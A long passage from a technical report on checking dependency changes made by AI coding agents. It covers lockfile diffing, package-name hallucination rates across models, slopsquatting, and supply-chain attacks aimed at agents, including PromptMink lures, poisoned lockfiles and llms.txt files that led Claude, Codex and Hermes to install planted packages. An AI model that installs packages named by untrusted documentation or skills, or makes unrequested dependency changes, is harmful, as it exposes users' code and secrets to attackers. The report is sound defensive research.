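missing     = rebuild(L_b, M_h) \ L_h

drift       = remainder ∩ rebuild(∅, M_h)
unexplained = remainder \ rebuild(∅, M_h)
```

The remainder contains every entry in the submitted lockfile that the manifest change doesn't account for. The missing set contains expected entries that the submitted lockfile lacks, such as platform variants that the agent's machine left out.

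The last two lines use another rebuild that starts without a lockfile, so the package manager chooses the newest version it can for every package. If a package in the remainder also appears in that rebuild, updating the project would have produced it, and drift is a good explanation. Drift may still be unwelcome, since a malicious new release would appear in the rebuild along with the harmless ones.

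Computing rebuild(L_b, M_b), which leaves the manifest unchanged, also shows what the package manager would have changed for anyone who ran an install that day, including updates that a colleague forgot. In training, where an agent attempts the same task many times from the same base, one rebuild can serve all the attempts.

### The date-parsing example with 42 changed entries

Suppose the date-parsing project is larger than before and package-c has dependencies of its own. The agent again adds package-b, and the manifest diff is still one new package. The lockfile diff now touches 42 entries, of which these are a sample:

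```
+    "node_modules/package-b": {
+      "version": "4.0.2",
+      "dependencies": { "package-c": "^1.0.0" }
+    },
+    "node_modules/package-c": {
+      "version": "1.2.0",
+      "dependencies": {
+        "package-e": "^2.0.0",
+        "package-f": "^1.1.0",
+        "package-g": "^5.0.0"
+      }
+    },
     "node_modules/package-d": {
-      "version": "1.4.2",
+      "version": "1.4.3",
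       "dev": true
     },
+    "node_modules/package-g-win32-arm64": {
+      "version": "5.3.1",
+      "optional": true,
+      "os": ["win32"],
+      "cpu": ["arm64"]
+    },
     "node_modules/package-k": {
+      "license": "MIT",
       "version": "0.9.0"
     },
+    "node_modules/package-x": {
+      "version": "2.0.1"
+    },
```

Twelve entries, including package-k, have only gained a licence field. Stripping the metadata removes them and leaves 30.

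Tracing explains 21 of the 30. Package-b is in the manifest, and package-c, package-e, package-f and package-g all trace back to it. The other 16 are variants of package-g, which contains compiled code and has one variant for each combination of operating system and processor. A Linux machine would install one of the 16. Counting all of them as additions would make the agent's change look far larger than it was.

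The regeneration test agrees with the trace. The rebuilt lockfile contains the same 21 new entries but still has package-d at 1.4.2, so adding package-b didn't cause the upgrade. Eight of the nine entries in the remainder, package-d and seven other dependencies of the test runner, also appear at the same versions in the rebuild that starts with no lockfile.

| Entries | Number | How the procedure sorts them |
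|---|---|---|
| Licence field only | 12 | Gone after stripping |
| package-b | 1 | Direct addition in the manifest |
| package-c, -e, -f and -g | 4 | Traced to package-b and present in the rebuild |
| Variants of package-g | 16 | Traced to package-b, optional, limited to one platform |
| package-d and seven others | 8 | Drift |
| package-x | 1 | Unexplained |

The agent probably did more than run `npm install package-b`, since that command would not have changed the eight drifted packages. It may have run `npm update`, or deleted the lockfile after an error. If nobody wanted those upgrades, the easiest repair is to replace the submitted lockfile with the rebuilt one.

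Package-x is different because no package depends on it and package.json doesn't mention it. A good next check is the lockfile's opening entry, which repeats the dependency lists from package.json. If package-x is there, the agent probably installed it and then deleted the line from package.json by hand, which the command log could confirm. If it isn't there, a bad merge repair could have left it behind, or someone could have edited the lockfile directly. No formula can determine which explanation is right, but a person now has one entry to investigate instead of 42.

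For a program that looks for unrequested additions, the result is a single candidate, package-b, with package-x as a question for the reviewer.

### Changed addresses and hashes

Discarding hashes and simplifying addresses removes a lot of noise, but it can also hide an attack. In lockfile poisoning, an attacker edits the lockfile so that a familiar package name points to a malicious archive. The name and version can stay the same, and the attacker can supply a hash that matches the malicious archive, so the package manager's hash check will pass.

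Reviewers are unlikely to notice a changed hash. The developers Gamage and colleagues interviewed look at names, addresses, versions and the number of indirect dependencies when they review a lockfile, but none of them pays attention to the hashes, which they trust the package manager to verify.

A program should therefore compare the hashes it set aside for every package whose name, version and source haven't changed. Hashes can differ for harmless reasons. npm accepts both SHA-1 and SHA-512 hashes, and a tool may replace one with the other. Each hash begins with the name of its kind, so the program can easily recognise this case, download the archive and check that it matches both. In Go, a developer may release a package again under the same version number. One of the interviewed developers described the checksum errors that followed, because Go's proxy had already stored the original.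 Fixing a date parser is unlikely to cause either change, so a changed hash in an agent's pull request is worth checking even if it turns out to be harmless.

The program should report a download address that changes from https to http, or to a host that appears nowhere in the base. It doesn't need to report a change from http to https, which is an improvement, or a change between registries the project already uses, which is routine. pnpm and Poetry lockfiles mostly don't record an address, so the hash is the main evidence for those projects.

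Gamage and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone adds a duplicate entry for a package, with a modified archive and its hash. The set comparison would miss this, because the program drops the hashes, and two records that differ only in their hashes then become one. Many JSON parsers also silently keep only the last of two entries with the same key. The program therefore has to check for duplicates first, using a parser that reports them.

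The regeneration test won't find a tampered entry that was already in the base, because the package manager normally keeps existing entries. Checking the lockfile against the registry can find one. Yarn does this in its hardened mode, which is on by default for pull requests in public GitHub repositories, according to Yarn's *Security*. The mode fetches each package's metadata again and, as DevClass reported when Yarn 4.0 introduced it, checks that the lockfile's choices are coherent. It makes installation considerably slower, so Yarn recommends using it in only one of a project's automated jobs.

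### When the rebuild is unreliable

The test relies on returning the registry to an earlier state, which is only partly possible. A date limit hides later releases but can't restore deleted ones. One of the interviewed Python developers gave the example of a library that publishes a version at 9 a.m. and deletes it at 10. A lockfile written at 9:30 contains that version, but nobody can install it after 10. If an agent wrote the lockfile, the rebuild would choose another version and the agent's entry would end up in the remainder. The same can happen in Rust when maintainers withdraw a release, because Cargo ignores withdrawn versions unless they are already in the lockfile.

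uv's date limit has other gaps. It depends on the registry giving an upload time for each file, which PyPI does but some private registries don't, and uv treats a file without one as unavailable. The limit also doesn't apply to packages from git repositories. For a package manager with no date limit, the test has to run soon after the agent finishes. The right moment is in any case when the agent ran its install, and the time of submission is only an approximation. If several days passed in between, a version that was the newest on the first day may appear in neither rebuild.

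Differences between machines cause errors too. If the agent used npm 11 through a company's proxy and the reviewer uses npm 10 with the public registry, the two lockfiles may list different platform variants. Running the test in a copy of the agent's environment avoids this. Otherwise, the program can separately list optional packages restricted to certain operating systems or processors, as long as they trace back to a package in the rebuild.

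Many projects have no base lockfile. Nearly all of the Go projects that Gamage and colleagues examined had committed one, but only 3 of the 323 Gradle projects had. Gradle creates a lockfile only if developers configure it and add a flag to the command, whereas the other six package managers create one by default. Developers may also leave the file out on purpose. Of the six interviewed developers who did so, four said their project was a library, and a library's lockfile doesn't affect the library's users.

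In these projects the program can build two lockfiles from nothing, one from the base manifest and one from the head manifest, with the same tool and the same date limit:

```
effect of the manifest change = rebuild(∅, M_h) \ rebuild(∅, M_b)
```

Both rebuilds use the same releases, so version drift does not appear in the difference between them. In the date-parsing example, the difference would be package-b, its four transitive packages and the 16 variants. It would not show which versions the agent ran its tests with, and there would be no earlier hashes to compare.

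## Why models invent package names, and how often

A coding agent can name a package that nobody has published, an error researchers call package hallucination. If the agent tries to install it, the package manager normally reports that it can't find the package and adds nothing to the lockfile. If the agent edits the manifest by hand and never runs an install, the invented name stays in the manifest with no match in the lockfile, which a program can easily detect by comparing the two files. That check fails once somebody has registered the name, as attackers do in slopsquatting, because the install then succeeds and the new entry looks like any other.

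### How a plausible name comes about

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to how probable it is given the text so far. A package name may take several tokens, and nothing in this process checks the name against a registry unless other software looks it up. A name made of familiar parts in a familiar order can therefore be very probable even if the package doesn't exist.

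*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives examples of npm names that models invented. In all of them, the scope, which is the first part of the name, already belongs to someone, so an attacker can't register them. When one prompt asked for a tool to draw a database diagram, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`. The `@dbml` scope is real and contains other packages, but this one doesn't exist. The rest of the name describes the conversion the user would need, so the model seems to have joined familiar parts.

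In another answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported two packages for sending out monitoring data:

```
@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http    (exists)
@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger         (does not exist)
```

Both names consist of "exporter", a kind of data, and a way of sending it. The model may have followed the naming convention of real packages to name one that nobody published. This is a guess based only on the finished name, since nobody observed how the model produced it.

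A model can also confuse two names for the same package. Python code uses a package's import name, while pip uses its distribution name. The two are often identical, but `import cv2` requires `pip install opencv-python`, and `import PIL` requires `pip install Pillow`. When the names differ, the import name is wrong in an install command or manifest. Similarly, in JavaScript, the Ember framework ships its modules inside one main package, but a module name such as `@ember/service` looks like the name of a separate npm package.

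### The first large measurement

Most later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

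The researchers collected package names by searching the models' answers for install commands, by showing each model its own code and asking which packages the code required, and by asking each model which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024.

The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Many of these were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python. Overall, the models invented names more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

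Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented names by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Different models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one model.

### Which explanations have evidence

Random variation explains only some of the errors. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, and raising it produced more invented names. At the highest settings, the open models named more nonexistent packages than real ones. But when Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to more probable tokens, the rate of invented names also rose slightly, by 1.16% on average.

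Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, made eight small models always choose the most probable token. The average share of package names that were invented fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, but for the smallest DeepSeek model it rose in all four languages tested. An invented name is thus often the model's most probable answer, which fits with the names that recurred ten times out of ten.

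Most invented names are not simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% needed one or two changes, and 48.6% needed six or more. Churilov found more close matches among the 104 names that five newer models all invented. Of these, 54 were one change away from a registered package, and 81 were within two. Some may be misspellings, but PyPI has about 857,000 names, so an invented name can easily be close to a real one by chance.

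A model might have learned the name of a package that its developer later deleted, but this could explain only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names (0.17%). Confusion between languages may explain more, because 8.7% of those names belong to real npm packages, though some of these matches could be chance, since npm has millions of names.

Gaps in the training data probably contribute. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented more names, by about 10% on average, when the task concerned a recently popular question or package. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three recognised their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. A model can therefore write a package name in code that it would reject if asked directly.

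Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The models may have learned from the same web pages, where people refer to packages by import names or informal names, or they may all apply the same naming conventions too broadly. Both explanations are plausible, but Churilov tested neither, and Spracklen and colleagues call the underlying causes an open question. One could test the first explanation directly by searching a publicly available training dataset for the invented names. If they hardly ever appeared there, that explanation would look much weaker.

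### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave the 2024 study's prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt from each model. A program extracted package names from `pip install` and `npm install` commands and from import statements. It missed packages declared in other ways, such as in requirements files or in commands for uv, Poetry, Yarn and pnpm.

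In November, Churilov checked 2,464 candidate names against the live registries, using two independent lookup methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. If a package existed but was created after the model's answer, its name still counted as invented. Somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months.

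| Model | Invented, % of all package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. The rankings differ mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so the result may not represent the model's usual behaviour. The differences per mention among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant.

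DeepSeek is the only open model of the five, and its rate is close to the others. The large gap seen in 2024 between open and commercial models has therefore disappeared, at least among leading models. The exact DeepSeek version is somewhat uncertain, because some responses carried the identifier of a later one, V4 Flash.

The prompts also affected the rates. Across all five models, 4.79% to 5.44% of the packages named were invented when a language model had written the prompt, compared with 2.28% to 3.10% when the prompt was a Stack Overflow question. In both groups, prompts about recent topics had the higher rate.

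The best models' rates of invented Python package names, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and 3.63% for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, don't establish whether models have improved, because the two studies collected names differently. Less than 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's names came from install commands in its answers, and the rest came from asking it directly about packages. It named more than three packages per code sample, while Haiku's answers contained fewer than one on average. A model that has to list useful packages has more opportunities to invent one. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, since Spracklen and colleagues released them in January 2025.

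This difference in method might also help explain why every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Spracklen and colleagues chose not to read import statements because they don't reliably identify packages. Churilov did read them, then used a list of about 1,157 common Python import names to remove false alarms. Rarer import names remain in the count, which could raise the Python rate. Churilov attributes the result to Python's less regular package names, which is also possible.

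All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of nonexistent packages (42%). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, four of the npm names are Ember modules, which can be correct in an import statement, so some of their 148 mentions may not be errors.

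### How a count becomes too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. Other people have repeated these numbers widely. For example, *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an article on the security company Secure.com's website, used the 127 in July. Churilov's November version replaces both results, with rates about a fifth lower for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098 for these reasons:

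| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
| Result of the registry checks was unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

Import names caused the largest error. `import cv2` is correct code, but a program that looks for a PyPI package called cv2 may wrongly report a hallucination. Churilov now excludes such a name if it belongs to a real package and appears only in import statements. If it appears even once as something to install, it remains a candidate, because pip will fetch whatever package has that exact name.

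Outdated package lists caused the second-largest error. The earlier versions used lists from 2025, so any package published between then and April 2026 looked invented.

Churilov's stored data contained 139 shared names, not 127. Of the 121 for PyPI, 26 came only from correct import statements and three belonged to packages that already existed.

Counting modules that come with the language as invented packages can also inflate the rate. Python includes `os`, `math` and `json`, so nobody needs to install them from PyPI. When Djire and colleagues counted such modules as inventions, the average Python rate for their small models rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. With another generation method they tested, the error reached 9.4 percentage points. Churilov also checked for this mistake and found no cases.

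Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for models that run on a user's own computer. Most of its mistakes came from import names that differ from package names, so they added a table of 24 known pairs, such as cv2 and opencv-python. For security reasons, the detector consults the table only when PyPI has no package with the import name. PyPI has a package called pil that is not Pillow, so the detector can still flag a correct `import PIL`.

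Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package names as hallucinations, counting repeats, but 90 of those flags were for names that exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu regard these as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. However, pil alone accounts for 36 of the 90, and others are import names of real libraries, such as faiss and skimage, so many of the flagged imports were probably correct code. Raj and Sahu's overall rate of 21.7% therefore can't be compared with Churilov's.

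A program that looks for unrequested packages can mostly avoid this problem by reading names from the manifest, which uses distribution names. It only needs to match these to import names when it checks whether the project's code uses a package.

### Small models that run locally

Djire and colleagues tested small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which people often use because they run on modest hardware. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 tasks for each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, based on the descriptions of popular packages. They then asked the small models to list useful packages for each task.

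With ordinary settings, the share of package names that were invented ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the three families with two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Rates were generally higher for Ruby and Rust than for Python and JavaScript.

A few long lists can dominate these rates. The small Qwen model invented 63.1% of all the Rust packages it named, but the rate was 39.8% when Djire and colleagues calculated it for each prompt and averaged the results. Prompts that produced long lists tended to have a larger share of invented names. The overall rate is more useful for counting names that an attacker could register, while the per-prompt average is closer to what a user would see on a typical task.

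How often a model invents packages also depends on the task. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 Python prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from ordinary coding tasks to deliberate attempts to make it invent packages. After one retry, the detector flagged a package for none of the 20 data-engineering tasks but for 73.3% of the prompts in the hardest group. A single average for all 300 is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, especially since some of the flags were probably false alarms.

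### Requests for packages that do not exist

Sometimes the prompt contains the invented name. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that were impossible to fulfil or contained a trap, many of which named a nonexistent package. They gave these and 91 similar but possible requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels in 94% of 138 cases.

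When asked for code that used a made-up npm package to load settings from a file, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. The largest model supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip for it.

On average, the models accepted 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages with ordinary-looking names, compared with 87% for Rust, 63% for both Python and Go, and 33% for Java. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, they failed only 14% of the time.

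Larger models were better at recognising mathematically impossible tasks, but size helped less with missing packages. The largest model failed on all 22 requests involving nonexistent npm and Rust packages, and the best model, MiniMax-M3, failed on half. Caution about rejecting good requests doesn't generally explain these failures, since the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 feasible requests.

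The impossible requests presented as routine documentation work had a failure rate of 64%, compared with 44% for those presented as quick questions. This could matter for agents, which often receive tasks written as routine work. But each request appeared in only one form, so some of the difference may come from what was requested.

Two other studies put invented names in prompts, with different results. Djire and colleagues found that this raised the hallucination rate by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby the rate reached 80.9% to 95.2%. In Raj and Sahu's test of ten prompts, Llama 3.1 8B used one of the requested names exactly, changed three to similar names that the detector also flagged, and chose real packages for the other six. Perhaps their invented names were easier to recognise as invented, but ten prompts are too few to tell.

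Because a person had already invented the name in each case, these results don't measure how often models invent packages by themselves. They are more relevant to an agent working from a bug report or an old guide that contains a wrong package name. The user has then literally asked for that package but must have meant something else. The agent should find out what the user meant before adding any package, including a real one with a similar name.

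### Why these rates do not carry over to agents

The model had no access to a registry in any of these measurements, except where a study added a defence. An agent can look up a package before using it. Even if it doesn't, a failed install usually produces an error message, and the agent can then choose something else. In Sharma and colleagues' test of outdated versions, Claude Opus 5.5 usually checked the registry before declaring a Java package. Churilov's study explicitly excludes such agents.

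Djire and colleagues added information about real packages to the prompt, which reduced the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1% but raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models. An agent that searches a registry itself may do better, though a successful search only shows that a package exists.

Agents also need to name new packages less often, because they often work on projects that already have most of what they need. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found 2,128 added packages in 26,760 pull requests. At Churilov's rates, between 77 and 107 of those names would be invented. The true number is probably much lower, because an agent that tried to install a nonexistent package would normally have noticed the failure before opening the pull request.

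*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) reports one of the few measurements of how often agents try to install nonexistent packages. The paper studies an attack that uses skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. In comparison tests with an ordinary, harmless skill, Claude Code tried to install nonexistent packages in 3.33% of cases, OpenHands in 1.11% and OpenCode in 1.05%.

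These agents apparently all used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the paper's default model, so the result for Claude Code doesn't describe a Claude model. The rate at which the agents merely named a nonexistent package ranged from 1.12% to 2.02%. Without an agent, the same model did so in 3.53% of its answers to Python prompts from the 2024 study. This is consistent with agents making fewer such errors, but the tests used different task setups and are weak evidence about agents with current models.

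Newer models may invent package names more or less often than those Churilov tested in April 2026. Size and price are poor guides to the rate, even within one company's range, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov withdrew an earlier explanation for this difference, which relied on a mistaken belief about Haiku's settings, and now has none.

Researchers would need command logs as well as the finished changes to measure how often current agents invent package names. A failed install usually leaves the manifest and lockfile unchanged, so a dependency diff would miss invented names that the agent tried and then abandoned. The logs would also show whether the agent checked the registry first or learned from the error message that the package didn't exist.

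## Slopsquatting, planted packages and the vetting of a new name

In a slopsquatting attack, the attacker gives models ordinary programming tasks, collects the package names they invent, and registers some of those names with malicious code. Anyone who later follows a model's suggestion to install one of those names, or lets an agent follow it, installs the attacker's package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*).

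Two older attacks can produce similar-looking names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's internal one, and a badly configured package manager installs the public version instead.

Slopsquatting takes little money or effort. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on the scale of that study costs about $1,160 in model fees. Some invented names can't be registered, though. When Churilov sent an earlier list to PyPI's security team, the team replied that 41 of the names could be registered under its rules. The security company Socket reviewed the list's 18 npm names and ruled out six.

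### Names that spread without an attacker

Durnas describes the best-known early test in *What is Slopsquatting?*. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool comes with a different package, huggingface_hub. Lanyado uploaded a harmless, empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The test shows that an invented name can attract many installs, but not how many people got the name from a model, since the downloads would also include anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions.

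Another name, react-codeshift, spread through instructions written for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 skills written by a language model. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift with npx, although no such package existed. The name seems to combine jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code. People copied the skills, mostly by copying the whole repository, and someone translated them into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

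Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen writes that registry mirrors and security scanners usually account for the first day's downloads of such a package, and that downloads then drop to zero. Eriksen concludes that agents following the skills caused the later downloads. This is plausible, but people may also have followed the written instructions, and download counts don't show who ran a command.

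The case shows that a model's mistake can reach hundreds of repositories without an attacker. A researcher claimed the name before any attacker did, so this wasn't a slopsquatting attack. A dependency diff would have missed the package, since npx changes neither the manifest nor the lockfile.

People can also publish instructions that name packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025 and finding that it included a command to run a package nobody had published. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports a search from August 2026 in which researchers checked 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt files, which describe a site to AI agents. On 120 sites, a file pointed to a package or web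 domain that nobody had registered.

The researchers registered some of these names with packages that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. According to the researchers, Claude, Codex and Hermes all installed such packages. This is stronger evidence than the react-codeshift case that agents install whatever packages the documentation names, even inside large companies. But the missing names could have come from copying errors or renamed packages as easily as from a model.

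Even when a package with a plausible name is confirmed malware, it can be hard to tell whether the attackers were targeting mistakes by models or by people. Durnas gives the example of unused-imports, a malicious npm package that still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Its name is that of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports without the prefix, which a model or a person could easily drop. Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attackers had in mind.

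### The npm flood of August 2026

In August 2026, an attacker published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. Many people learned of it as a slopsquatting attack, largely because of the title of OpenSourceMalware's report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. The report itself says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted that wording, but the headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

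None of these reports compares the names with anything a model has produced. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a simpler explanation. The attacker seems to have used a program that combined recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. The attacker also created many npm accounts and published only a few packages from each.

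Dependency confusion fits the evidence better than slopsquatting. Many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35, and attackers use high numbers to make a public package outrank a company's internal one. The malware contained the web addresses of Russian financial companies. The Hacker News reports a suspected link to Moika, a dependency-confusion campaign from April 2026 with more than 250 packages. This evidence is not conclusive. A researcher could test the slopsquatting explanation by checking how many of the package names appear in stored model answers.

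The reported totals differ mainly because the companies counted different things. OpenSourceMalware lists 788 packages and Sonatype 846 "components", while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 865 artifacts from 789 packages. The larger numbers probably include several versions of some packages.

### PromptMink: a clean package with a malicious dependency

An attacker can also plant a real package and try to make agents choose it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The campaign used two layers of packages. The first layer consisted of lures, which offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Each lure depended on many popular packages, such as axios, and on one or more second-layer packages that carried the malicious payload.

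On 28 February 2026, a commit to an automated trading program called openpaw-graveyard added one of the lures. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author. A simplified view of the result looks like this:

```
manifest
  @solana-launchpad/sdk        lure, no malicious code

resolved dependency tree
  @solana-launchpad/sdk
    popular packages
    @validate-sdk/v2           payload, steals secrets
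```

The payload appeared to validate data while it collected files where projects often keep passwords and keys. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the machine and copied whole projects. The commit added only the lure, despite the title of Pezo's report, and the resolver then brought in the payload. A reviewer who read the manifest and then the lure's code would have found nothing malicious. Tracing the payload through the dependency graph would only have led back to the lure.

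Splitting the attack in two also made it hard to stop. npm removed an earlier payload on 7 October 2025. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then released a version of the lure that depended on the new package. The lure kept any reputation it had built. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

The commit doesn't show whether a person asked for the lure, whether Claude found it, or whether anyone approved the choice. A co-author line shows only that Claude took part. PromptMink shows that a commit made with an agent's help can add planted malware, but it isn't evidence of an unrequested addition.

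Pezo believes the attackers were targeting agents, because they published so many packages whose documentation boasts about how well they work. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, also wrote that it had used the same lure because the package had a function it needed. Pezo also claims that the packages have deceived agents more successfully than people, but two cases, with no count of human victims, are too few to support that.

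### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov measured registrations directly, partly because of an accidental disclosure. Churilov privately sent PyPI and Socket the names that all five tested models had invented, then accidentally made the list public the next day, 30 April 2026. It stayed public until 7 November. Churilov then compared the published names with other invented names that had never been public, following a plan set in advance.

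By November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison used only unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, and matched published and unpublished names by frequency and length. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

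Publishing the names therefore had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed a substantial one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, so an increase of two points, which would triple a rate of 1%, is still possible. Churilov calculates that, with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached at least about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and only one other public copy of the repository is known. A more widely seen list might have had a larger effect.

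Most of the registrations can't be classified. Of the 24 among the unpublished names, one contained malware that npm later removed, one was an empty package that its owner described as a reservation, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. The only published name that somebody registered led to a package with no code. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the rate of attack is probably lower than the 1.1% rate of registration.

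At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to packages that the registries removed as malware (13 on npm and 10 on PyPI). The models may have learned some of them from old instructions, and an attacker who can register such a name again already knows that people look for it. But public records of malware also include a lot of security research. According to OpenSourceMalware, between 25% and 41% of malicious packages from October 2024 to January 2025 came from researchers seeking bug bounties, so some of the 23 could be from such research. The rest don't prove slopsquatting either, because the attackers may have chosen the names without consulting a model.

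### Checking a new name

A program can vet each new package that a dependency diff reveals, but the diff can come too late to stop malware. Packages in the August flood ran their malicious code when imported, so an agent that ran its tests would have executed it before opening a pull request. It is safer to check each name before installation as well. Aikido's SafeChain, which Durnas describes, does this by intercepting npm, npx, Yarn and pnpm commands and looking up each package in Aikido's malware data. Both checks have to cover transitive packages, or they would miss PromptMink's payload, which was in a dependency of the lure package.

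**Existence.** The easiest check is to look the package up in a registry. The program should use the same registry as the project, because a company's internal packages will be missing from the public one. This check catches an invented name only until someone registers it. It can also raise false alarms if the program takes names from import statements. Hillah and colleagues collected 1,134 answers from six models to ordinary Python tasks, and only two names failed the lookup, dateutil and cv2. Both would have been false alarms, because they are the correct import names for real packages.

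A package that exists may already be known as malware. npm often replaces a malicious package with a placeholder, which still passes an existence check, so the program should recognise placeholders. It can also search OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages. These searches find only what somebody has already reported, but that can be enough. ReversingLabs had been detecting PromptMink's payload since October 2025, more than four months before the commit, so checking every package in the dependency tree against that company's data should have found it.

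A slopsquatter can only register a name after a model has invented it, so recent registration is a useful warning sign. Hillah and colleagues count a package as recent if its first release is less than 180 days old. This rule will flag some genuine packages, since every package is new at some point. It also misses attackers who wait out the 180 days. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023 and was still in the news in October 2026.

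A release delay applies the same idea to each version. The project refuses any release from the last few days, even of an old package, so that others have time to discover a problem. npm's `--before` and uv's `--exclude-newer`, the date limits that the regeneration test uses, can enforce the delay. A week is often too short. ReversingLabs began detecting PromptMink's first payload on 25 September 2025, and npm removed it 12 days later. The malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for much longer. A delay also postpones security fixes, which is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting the flaw being fixed.

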